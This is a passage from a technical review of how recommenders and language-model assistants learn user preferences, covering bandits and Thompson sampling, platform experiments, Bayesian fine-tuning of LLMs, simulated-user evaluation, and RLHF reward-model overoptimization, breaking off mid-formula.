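With a million books, 500 sampled users and sets of five, the greedy algorithm took 17.6 seconds per question, while two gradient methods took 3.1 and 1.0 seconds. With 1,682 films, the greedy algorithm took only 0.04 seconds, much less than either gradient method. The gradient methods are faster on large catalogues but can choose worse questions. On a dataset of 200,000 books, their first question had an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for the other methods, and their results depended heavily on the starting point.

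These experiments, also with simulated users, are further evidence that looking one step ahead has limits. On the film data, exhaustive search for the best pair reduced the decision loss most over the first two questions. But it needed six questions to cut the loss by about 90%, while a simple rule that showed the favourites of two randomly sampled users needed five.

### Bandits and repeated recommendations

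A system that books one hotel per trip or plays one video after another can't rely on the user to choose from a set of options. Researchers usually model this as a contextual bandit. In each round, a user arrives with some known features, called the context. The system picks one option and receives a reward, such as a click, for that option only. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) applied this model to choosing news articles in *A Contextual Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*.

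The usual measure of performance is cumulative regret, the decision loss added up over all T rounds:

R(T) = Σₜ [ reward of the best option in round t − reward of the option shown ]

Regret is calculated from average rewards, so luck in a single round doesn't affect it. If the assistant always books C for a traveller with w = 0.8, it loses 0.2 per trip, so its regret is 20 after 100 trips and keeps growing at the same rate. An assistant that learns what the traveller likes may lose more on the first few trips, but its regret then levels off.

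Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling are two standard ways to achieve this. An upper confidence bound adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's expected utility:

score = mean + c × standard deviation

Under the original hotel prior, w has a standard deviation of 0.245. With c = 1, A and B score 0.745 and C scores 0.6, so the assistant tries A or B. The cautious rule described earlier subtracted the standard deviation to protect the traveller from a bad booking. Adding it instead accepts that risk to gain information, which makes sense only if there will be later bookings to improve.

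Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one utility function at random from the posterior and shows the option that is best under it. After the traveller has picked A over B with β = 5, the three kinds of traveller have probabilities of 0.032, 0.333 and 0.635, so the assistant books B, C and A respectively with those probabilities. Its expected utility on this trip is 0.643, which is 0.038 less than if it booked A.

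This loss shrinks automatically as the posterior concentrates on one kind of traveller, because the assistant books other hotels less and less often. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) contrasts such methods with setting aside periods for purely random choices, which can be quite wasteful even in simple problems and can fail completely in more complicated ones.

However, Thompson sampling doesn't choose options for the information they provide. In the hotel example, it books C a third of the time, although booking C provides no information about w. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), a thesis on bandit theory, describes Thompson sampling's guarantees as generally slightly weaker than those of upper confidence bounds, but notes that the method often performs better in practice and takes much less computation.

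Thompson sampling also works better than an upper-confidence rule when feedback is delayed. Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* that an upper-confidence rule gives every user the same option until new results arrive. On a busy platform, that could mean a very large number of identical recommendations. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each user, so it keeps trying different options in the meantime.

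Dueling bandits combine repeated recommendations with comparisons. In each round, the system shows two options and learns only which one the user prefers. One common definition of regret averages how far the two options fall short of the best one. If a traveller with w = 0.8 sees A and B, this regret is (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3, even if they pick A. Viappiani and Boutilier would count no loss, because the traveller gets the better hotel. Their result that a system needn't sacrifice good recommendations to ask good questions therefore depends on the assumption that showing a bad option is harmless if the user doesn't pick it.

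### How a system confirms its own errors

A system that always shows the option with the highest estimate can stop showing a good one after a little bad luck. Suppose an established video satisfies 40% of viewers, and a new one would satisfy 80%. The system starts with a uniform prior for the new video, so it estimates 50% and shows it. The first viewer dislikes it with probability 0.2. If that happens, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the system goes back to the old video and never collects the evidence about the new one that could correct the mistake.

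Under Thompson sampling, the new video would still have a 36% chance of being recommended next, so the system would probably detect its error soon.

Checking predictions against past data won't reveal this kind of error if the data cover only what the system showed. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a closed feedback loop in which users respond to what they see, the system treats those responses as confirmation of their tastes, and it then offers them a narrower range of content.

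A recommender can also learn from how users respond to changes that the platform makes for other reasons. In a field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a temporary campaign to promote social good had lasting effects on users' feeds and engagement, and presented evidence that the recommender had learned from behaviour the campaign induced. The study suggests that platforms could use such interventions deliberately to discover preferences that ordinary recommendations don't reveal.

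### Experiments on live platforms

Thompson sampling was not very popular when *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011) found it highly competitive on simulated and real data and argued that it should become a standard baseline. Large platforms have since tested it on their own users.

Han and colleagues used it at Google to choose thumbnails for short videos. Each video had fewer than ten candidate images, and the system learned which one led to satisfied viewing. About 5% of users saw the images it chose, while a control group saw a fixed frame from the middle of each video. Satisfied click-through, which counts clicks followed by signs of satisfaction such as longer viewing or likes, rose by 1.72%, and satisfied engagement rose by 3.23%.

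Two other tests suggest that most of the gain came from learning from viewers' responses. Showing candidate images at random lowered satisfied click-through by 0.86%, so variety alone didn't help. Using a better model to pick one fixed image raised the four main measures by only 0.04% to 0.08%. Han and colleagues measured the main effect over the last seven days of a test that ran for weeks, so the reported gain leaves out much of the performance lost earlier, while the system was learning.

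The choice of prior affects that loss. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies thumbnails on the gaming platform Roblox, where the system updates its estimates only every few hours. A uniform prior gives a new thumbnail an expected success rate of 50%. If the current best thumbnail has a known success rate of 9%, the new one beats it in 91% of draws until the next update, however bad the new one is.

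Their remedy is to choose the prior so that a new thumbnail's draw beats the current winner's with a set probability, such as 3% or 10%. In a 20-day experiment that assigned whole games to different versions, the 3% setting raised the rate at which players started a game and stayed for a minimum time by 0.20%, and the 10% setting raised it by 0.19%. The share of views that went to thumbnails that turned out not to be the best fell from 64.1% to 52.1% with the 3% setting and to 50.6% with the 10% setting.

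The experiment doesn't show that the new prior caused all of this gain. The control version discarded everything it had learned about a game's existing thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, while the new version kept that information. Keeping the old data might have produced much of the gain by itself.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) uses a simulation based on a field test of messages to separate losses during learning from the quality of the final choice. Thompson sampling was barely better at finding the best message than showing every candidate equally often. Its main benefit was smaller losses during the search. Including more candidates improved the final choice more than using Thompson sampling did.

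### Measuring the long-term value of exploration

Ordinary experiments can miss a major benefit of exploration, because when the system shows new videos to one group of users and some become popular, the control group can see those videos too. Su and colleagues solved this by dividing both the users and the videos. For example, 5% of users might explore 5% of the videos, while a control group of the same size sees only a different 5%.

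The exploring system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it was no longer eligible for these places. Over three months, 48% more videos went on to receive at least 10,000 further positive responses than in the control group. The increase was 51% at a threshold of one million and 54% at ten million, so exploration found videos that became very popular as well as videos with small audiences.

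Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week test of whether a larger selection benefits users, in which they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the effect grew over time. Together, the two experiments suggest that exploration helps users in the long run, but the link between them is indirect because removing videos at random may not have the opposite effect of adding newly discovered ones, and the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

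They also tested a form of Thompson sampling directly. The system applied Bayesian linear regression to the last layer of the neural network that ranked videos, which gave a distribution of possible scores for each video. It then ranked each video by a random draw from that distribution instead of by the predicted score. Over six weeks, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of topics to which a user responded positively rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily users also increased. The uncertainty of the estimates was higher for new and unpopular videos but hardly depended on how active the user was.

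Most of this evidence is about learning which items are good, which is easier than learning what one person values. Google's thumbnail system searches for one best image for all viewers, so millions of people can contribute evidence, whereas a travel assistant has to learn about one traveller from a few trips.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) comes closer to that problem by using a language model to suggest interests that a user might have but hasn't yet shown. In a live test of more than 30 days on a video platform with billions of users, the suggestions significantly increased viewing of new topics. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) tested a recommender designed to take curiosity into account. In an experiment with 516,201 people, viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, about a quarter of the length of an average video. But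 sparking curiosity is different from reducing uncertainty about someone's preferences, and watching for longer doesn't necessarily make a person better off.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

On a large platform, the people who see an untested video bear the risk that it is bad, while later viewers and the video's creator get much of the benefit. When *Online Matching* (2023) divided a large collection of new videos into ten parts and used 6% of user traffic to explore one of them, overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. But people who happen to see several poor videos in a row can still have a worse experience than this average suggests.

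Creators also care about how much a system explores. In the Roblox experiment, new thumbnails became the winner about 72% of the time whether their initial chance of beating the current best was 3% or 10%. Roblox chose 10%, partly because game developers could barely see the 3% on their traffic charts and might conclude that the system was ignoring their new images.

When a personal assistant explores, the user who bears the loss also gets the benefit, but only if they keep using the assistant. Suppose a stay at A would reveal w exactly. Booking A instead of C would then lower expected utility by 0.1 on this trip and raise it by 0.133 on each later one, so one later trip would make up for the loss on average.

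How much a traveller loses on the trial stay at A also depends on their tastes. Someone with w = 0.2 would lose 0.4, while someone with w = 0.8 would gain 0.2. Letting travellers choose between A and B would lead to much smaller losses. If they choose correctly, those with w = 0.2 or 0.8 get 0.2 more than they would from C, and those with w = 0.5 lose only 0.1.

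## Language-model assistants that infer a user's preferences

A language model reads a conversation as text and writes a reply. It has no separate component that stores a probability for each kind of user, but it could still recommend what a Bayesian assistant would recommend given the same evidence.

### The flight task

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated travellers choosing flights. Each traveller has a separate hidden weight for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight has five possible levels, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. Excluding the traveller with no preferences leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible travellers.

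In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the traveller chose. After each round, the researchers measured how often it picked the traveller's favourite flight in 100 new sets of three. They compared the model with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule exactly.

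| Accuracy (%) | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Five of the eight models gained three points or less over the last four rounds, while people playing the assistant's role gained eight. Asking the models to reason step by step, giving them the flights as plain numbers, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference.

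Training helped much more. Qiu and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, three of the smaller models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, it was the Bayesian Assistant, which often guesses wrong in the early rounds. The researchers then tested the models on flights and on two tasks that weren't in the training examples. The table shows accuracy after the last round.

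| Task and model | Untrained | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
| Web shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
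| Web shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training on the true answers in every case. The hotel example suggests why. Before the traveller has revealed anything, the true answer is A, B or C with equal probability, depending on a weight hidden from the model. A model trained on true answers is therefore given three conflicting answers for the same situation. The Bayesian Assistant would recommend C every time, because C is the best choice given the conversation so far.

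The shopping result is the most useful in practice, because the task uses real products with free-form descriptions, and writing a full Bayesian model for it would be very difficult. Training directly on shopping conversations still worked better than training on flights.

### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without representing anything like its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the models from the flight study, mainly Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true answers. When it was wrong, it also favored the assistant's second choice over its last choice more strongly, giving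 them average probabilities of 52% and 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version.

The researchers looked for beliefs using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. In both trained versions, the probes could recover the probabilities that Bayes' rule prescribes for the traveller's weights, starting in the middle layers. The probes were more accurate on the version trained on guesses, and recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

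A probe can find information that the model never uses. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore inserted a belief into the model, such as a strong preference for low prices, by blending in the average activations from 500 conversations where that belief was strong. They then checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. A model that ignored the insertion would score about 0.5.

| | Trained on guesses | Trained on true answers |
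|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Score after inserting a belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement if an exact calculation uses the probed beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

For the last row, expected utilities were calculated outside the model from the beliefs found by the probes. This hardly improves the score of the version trained on guesses, so that version already uses its beliefs well, and its remaining errors come mostly from the beliefs themselves. The version trained on true answers gains 0.09, so it contains information about the traveller that doesn't reach its recommendations. Inserting the better model's beliefs into it raised its score from 0.52 to only 0.61.

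This is fairly good evidence that Bayesian training changes more than surface behaviour, but the mechanism isn't a straightforward implementation of Bayes' rule. The insertion had to cover eight layers and more than 30 positions in the text, and changing a single position had no effect. Restricting the flow of information so that the model had to update round by round reduced agreement from 0.84 to 0.56. Agreement fell only to 0.68 when the model could gather evidence from all the rounds at once.

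All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025, so the accuracy figures for models that were not fine-tuned are a poor guide to current assistants such as GPT-6 Astra. The fine-tuned models are small, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length before answering, would benefit in the same way. *BayesBench* (2026) is a broader test that could be run on newer models. It uses evidence from coin flips, film ratings, social judgements and medical triage.

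### Reasoning in text alone

In the simplest design, the language model itself asks questions, reads the answers and recommends something. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) tested how far training can improve this design when the model also has to choose its own questions. In the paper's film task, a simulated viewer has hidden weights for eight attributes. The model asks ten questions, each comparing two films the viewer has seen, and then recommends one of 40 others.

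The teacher was a Bayesian program that chose questions by information gain. Llama 3.1 8B learned from the teacher's conversations, which either contained only the questions and the final recommendation or also included the teacher's current estimate of the weights before each question.

| | Recommended the viewer's best film |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.2% |
| Trained on questions and recommendations | 8.5% |
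| Trained with written beliefs | 34.5% |
| Bayesian teacher | 41.0% |

The second model collected useful evidence but failed to work out what followed from it. Giving it the teacher's questions hardly helped, but using a Bayesian calculation to make the recommendation from the model's own questions and answers recovered much of the teacher's success. Writing down the estimated weights, and then a score for each film, turned that calculation into steps the model could carry out.

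The model with written beliefs scored 90.0 out of 100 on how highly the viewer ranked the film it recommended. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from 2025 without this training, scored 84.3, and random picks would score about 50.

Li, Chang and Garcia also trained models on a word-guessing game and a puzzle about hidden circuits, but a model trained on any two of the three tasks did no better on the third than an untrained model. In the flight study, training did transfer to hotels and shopping, but these are much closer to flights than circuits are to films. All three of the flight study's tasks require the model to infer a person's preferences from their choices among described options. Those models may have learned a general method for that kind of problem, but probably not a general ability to reason with probabilities.

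### OPEN and GUIDE: a language model with an explicit posterior

In another design, a separate program handles the probabilities and the language model talks to the user. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to news recommendations in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 first lists ten features an article might have, such as being about science, and ranks them by likely importance. The ranking sets the prior, which assumes that users differ more on the higher-ranked features.

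The program uses a particle filter, which represents the posterior as a collection of possible weight vectors. Each question compares two imaginary articles with two features each, which allows 990 questions. The program picks the question with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into ordinary language with example articles. After the user answers, the program gives more weight to the vectors that made the answer likely, fits a Gaussian to the weighted collection and draws a new collection from it.

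Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on people, with about 40 in each of six conditions. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs. The study combined different methods of asking questions and predicting choices, so it can compare each separately. Given answers to the same questions, the particle filter predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. When the particle filter made the predictions, OPEN's questions worked better than GPT-4's. GPT-4 was still needed to put the questions into words, because participants who saw raw feature lists instead did significantly worse, and one was "thoroughly confused".

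The score was each method's improvement in accuracy over time, relative to its accuracy before the first answer. This rewards fast learning, but it also gives a method with a poor starting guess more room to improve. The test covered one subject, a fixed list of features and a model from 2023. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did far better than OPEN's comparisons, so limiting people to two options loses some of the information they could give.

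*GUIDE* addresses that last problem by letting several kinds of question update the same particle filter. When a user writes a sentence about what they want, a language model scores how strongly the sentence bears on each dimension of preference, and a formula converts the scores into a likelihood. The designers' formula determines the strength of the evidence, and it isn't based on data about how people with different preferences talk. GUIDE takes its prior from a survey of American investors, and a developer can read and edit each rule derived from the survey before it affects a user.

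The test used 75 investment portfolios, and Claude Sonnet 5 played five types of investor. After one question, GUIDE's average decision loss was 0.278, compared with 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL, an earlier method that learns which options a user likes without modelling separate features. After five questions, GUIDE's loss was 0.038, over 90% lower than theirs.

Most of the early advantage came from the prior and from a first phase that looks for relevant dimensions. A version of GUIDE with both, but only pairwise questions, started at 0.279, while versions without them started above 0.44. The extra kinds of question helped over the first five turns but later made the recommendations less stable. For two of the investors, the pairwise version ended with a lower loss.

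GUIDE compared less favourably with ordinary language models than with OPEN. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini ran the interviews without any Bayesian component, GUIDE reached its lowest loss sooner than they did for two of the five investors and was only competitive for the other three. All five investors were simulated, and their utility functions were linear in the portfolios' recorded features. GUIDE assumes this form, whereas OPEN had to use features that a language model made up.

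### VISTA: a learned user vector

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) represents the user by a latent vector of 32 numbers, of the kind described earlier. One network, trained on the World Values Survey, turns a person's answers into a Gaussian posterior over the vector. A second network converts the posterior mean into a small change to the internal activations of Llama 3 8B, which then answers new questions as that person might. The language model itself stays the same for everyone, and the user's answers don't have to be in the prompt.

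The survey data covered 5,652 people in the United States and Britain, who each answered about 130 questions on religion, politics, trust and other topics. Given the full set of a person's supplied answers, VISTA predicted the rest 2.6 percentage points more accurately than the same language model with those answers in its prompt. The two were about equally accurate on the questions that divide people most. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of a long prompt.

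VISTA also uses its posterior to choose the question expected to be most informative about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to be only a small fraction as informative as the first. On average, it stopped after 8 of 131 questions, with 94% of the accuracy gain from the full questionnaire. A standard adaptive test reached at most 42%, but it places each person on a single scale, which suits an exam better than a survey of values on 15 topics. On a second survey, VISTA achieved 63% of the gain with a quarter of the questions.

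Xu and colleagues point out several weaknesses. The change to the language model depends only on the posterior mean, so the system treats a user it knows nothing about the same as one it has confidently placed near the average. On the second survey, personalization lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for answers where the person agreed with the majority, although the overall effect was positive. Also, what people say about their values in a survey is only modestly related to what they do.

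No experiment has compared all three designs on the same users. The best-supported conclusion is that language models, at least the older ones in these studies, make poor use of the evidence they collect when they act on it. OPEN's particle filter outperformed GPT-4 when both had the same answers, and a Bayesian calculation made better use of the film model's conversations than the model itself did. When Qiu and colleagues asked their models to rate a traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, recommendations calculated from those ratings were generally more accurate than the ones the models made directly. An explicit calculation is therefore worthwhile when a designer can list the relevant features, as with flights or portfolios. When nobody can list them, it is more practical to train a model to imitate a Bayesian one in a simpler task.

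### Whether to ask, relax a requirement or act

An assistant also has to recognize when it doesn't need to know more about users' preferences. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one member hasn't said which of two apartments they prefer. If the same apartment is best for the group either way, asking has an EVOI of zero. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commuting limits, knowing more about their preferences won't help either, and the assistant should suggest the smallest change to those limits that makes a choice possible.

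In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 4,320 paired problems of this kind about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching people. In each pair, the assistant should act on one problem and ask a question or propose a change on the other. An exact solver determined the right decision for each problem.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were both good at detecting missing information but worse at recognizing when it didn't matter. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 92.6% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14% on those problems and less than 1% on the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on problems where it should have acted.

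The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In a separate set of 540 pairs, Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98.3% when the instructions also specified what each type of answer had to contain. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved too. On the main problems, asking the models to list supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference, also improved their decisions. Reminding them that they could ask a question made little difference. The needless questions may therefore be partly due to vague instructions, and designers can reduce them by making the model check whether each possible answer would change its choice.

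These problems leave out the harder part of the decision described earlier, which is accounting for probabilities and the burden of asking. The right answer depends only on whether some action is acceptable in every case, so a question that could change the booking counts as necessary even if it isn't worth the traveller's time. *Value of Information* (2026) comes closer to the full calculation. For flight choices, it prompts a language model to estimate the probability of each possible preference and to write a multiple-choice question that would help decide among the flights.

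An earlier study, *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite error. It gave 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic problems in mathematics, science, medicine and social reasoning, along with a simulated user who had hidden preferences about the explanation. For example, one patient might want reassurance and plain language, and another technical detail. The models could ask up to five questions but asked fewer than 1.5 on average.

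The researchers compared the personalized responses with those the same model gave without trying to personalize. For 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the personalized responses suited users worse on average. The paper's abstract describes this as 29% of attempts, but each of the 210 figures is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations in which personalization made the response worse could be higher or lower.

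Overall, asking more questions correlated with better results (0.45). But when models had to ask a fixed number of questions, increasing that number made their answers fit the user worse in mathematics and better in social reasoning. Personalization also made the answers less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of the problems without it, 61.8% when they had the user's full profile and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of that loss can't come from bad questions, since it appeared when models had the full profile and didn't need to ask.

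The two studies disagree partly because they test different kinds of problems. In PrefDisco, every user has hidden preferences that matter, so a model that stops asking early usually misses something. Half the problems in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* need no question, and the models it tests are also newer. CAPE, which some of the same researchers later developed for similar tasks, always asks five questions, so it doesn't have to decide how many to ask.

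PrefDisco's scores depend on language models, which wrote the users, selected the preferences that matter and graded the responses. When three people checked which preferences were relevant in 20 scenarios, the models' selections agreed with the majority view 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. It is therefore hard to know whether a response scored as worse would have bothered a real person.

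### Simulated users and model judges

Most of the results above come from simulated users, so it matters how closely simulated users resemble people. *AutoSim* (2026) compared them with real users in conversational search. Real users wrote 12.8 words per message on average, while a language model playing a user wrote 37.5, in polite and complete sentences. Given one message of each kind, a classifier could tell which was which about 88% of the time. The simulated users' queries almost never retrieved the same passages as the real users' queries. Telling the model to be brief, or showing it real messages to imitate, changed the length of its messages but left them nearly as easy to tell apart from real ones.

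These differences can make an assistant look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that assistants succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered everything relevant at the start, tolerated the assistant's mistakes and never showed real frustration. An assistant hardly needs to decide what to ask such a user. PrefDisco's simulated users, by contrast, answer only the question they are asked, so it may exaggerate the need to ask.

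*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) evaluated 24 user simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between simulated and real users, so choosing a different simulator doesn't solve the problem. The gap also matters for training, because an assistant trained with cooperative, well-organized simulated users may learn habits that don't work with real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies this by training assistants with different simulators and testing how well they work with humans.

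Language models are more reliable as judges, at least for some questions. In the same search experiments, *AutoSim* found that a model's judgements of whether a passage was relevant already agreed with those of human assessors. Outsiders can assess relevance, but it is much harder for them to tell whether an explanation suits a particular person. *PRISM-X* (2026) separates judging from conversing by giving GPT-4o the profile of a real participant. In one condition, it ranks four conversations that the participant had. In the other, it holds its own conversations with the same four assistants before ranking them. Comparing both rankings with the participant's own can show whether the errors come from judging or from conversing.

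The flight study shows that replacing simulated users with real people can change the conclusions considerably. Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people, who stated their preferences and then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The untrained models had performed close to chance with most simulated travellers. They did well with real ones from the start, but still didn't improve over the rounds. Real travellers mostly want similar things, such as lower prices, so a model's general knowledge is a good prior. That knowledge was no use with the simulated travellers, who were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones.

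When real people made the choices, models trained on Bayesian guesses still did better than those trained on true answers, and at least some did better than the untrained versions. Every method was less accurate than with simulated travellers, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. The models trained on Bayesian guesses also beat the Bayesian Assistant that produced those guesses. That assistant started from a uniform prior and judged each set of preferences by whether it was compatible with the traveller's choice, which makes little allowance for inconsistent behaviour. This result is a good reason to give a Bayesian assistant a realistic prior and response model, but it doesn't show that a language model would beat an assistant that had both.

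## Reward models in language-model training and their uncertainty

Developers usually train a language-model assistant before release on many thousands of human judgements about which responses are better. This training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also infers a utility function and acts on it. But the standard version estimates a single reward function for everyone and does not maintain a posterior distribution over reward functions.

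### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with annotators, who compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The developer then trains a reward model, a neural network that gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely under the Bradley–Terry formula. It fixes β at 1, because choices can't separate β from the scale of the scores. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to maximize

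average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, and λ sets the penalty for drifting. The policy that maximizes this expression is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and the first has a reward 1 higher than the second. The policy writes the first response 73% of the time if λ = 1, and over 99% of the time if λ = 0.2.

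A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N responses and the user sees the one with the highest score. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found that best-of-N sampling came close to the highest reward possible at each level of divergence, but needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt at high divergence. Three common training methods fell well short of the highest possible reward.

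RLHF optimizes the estimated reward as if it were exact, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, does the same less visibly. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to give the reward that the policy implies:

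r(x, y) = λ × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the result is still a single maximum-likelihood estimate.

### Why optimization finds the errors

The off-switch paper showed that an agent that can't learn more about the reward loses nothing by replacing its posterior with the mean. Dropping the posterior would therefore do little harm if the reward model's scores were posterior means. But maximum-likelihood scores, unlike posterior means, don't move towards the average when there is little evidence.

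Suppose two responses both have a true reward of 0, and their estimated rewards have random errors with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Each response has the higher estimate half the time. The higher estimate is too high by 0.79 on average when it belongs to the first response, and by 0.01 when it belongs to the second.

As the number of responses grows, an uncertain one becomes more likely to score highest. With 50 responses of each kind, the highest-scoring response is almost always an uncertain one, and its score is about 2.25 too high. Even if every uncertain response were worse by 1, one of them would still score highest more than 99% of the time. Posterior means from a correct model don't have this problem. However many responses the system searches, the one with the highest posterior mean is on average as good as its score.

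Barla and colleagues give an example in which two responses have nearly equal estimated rewards, but the slightly higher estimate is much more uncertain. They consider the other response the more reasonable choice. They are right if the estimates are above-average maximum-likelihood scores, because the more uncertain score is probably more inflated. If the estimates are correct posterior means, the response with the more uncertain estimate is still slightly better in expectation, so rejecting it requires another reason for caution.

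*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the damage by using a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, so that the true reward was known. As the policy drifted from the starting model, the true reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning is

true gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 and is back to zero at about 55. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

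A low penalty for drifting makes scoring errors much more harmful. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error in a response's score multiplies the response's weight in the policy by exp(error / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Overestimating a response's score by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 1.6 if λ = 1, but by 148 if λ = 0.1.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

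σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 4.2σ, and a divergence above 8.7 can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7σ. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

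### Ensembles and cautious scores

The penalty for drifting limits overoptimization, but it applies equally whether or not the training data support the reward model's score for a change. An ensemble can help to tell these cases apart. The developer trains several reward models on the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty.

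*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean isn't conservative, because one model that greatly overestimates a response can still raise its average score.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are versions of one formula:

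cautious reward = −λ × log E[exp(−r / λ)]

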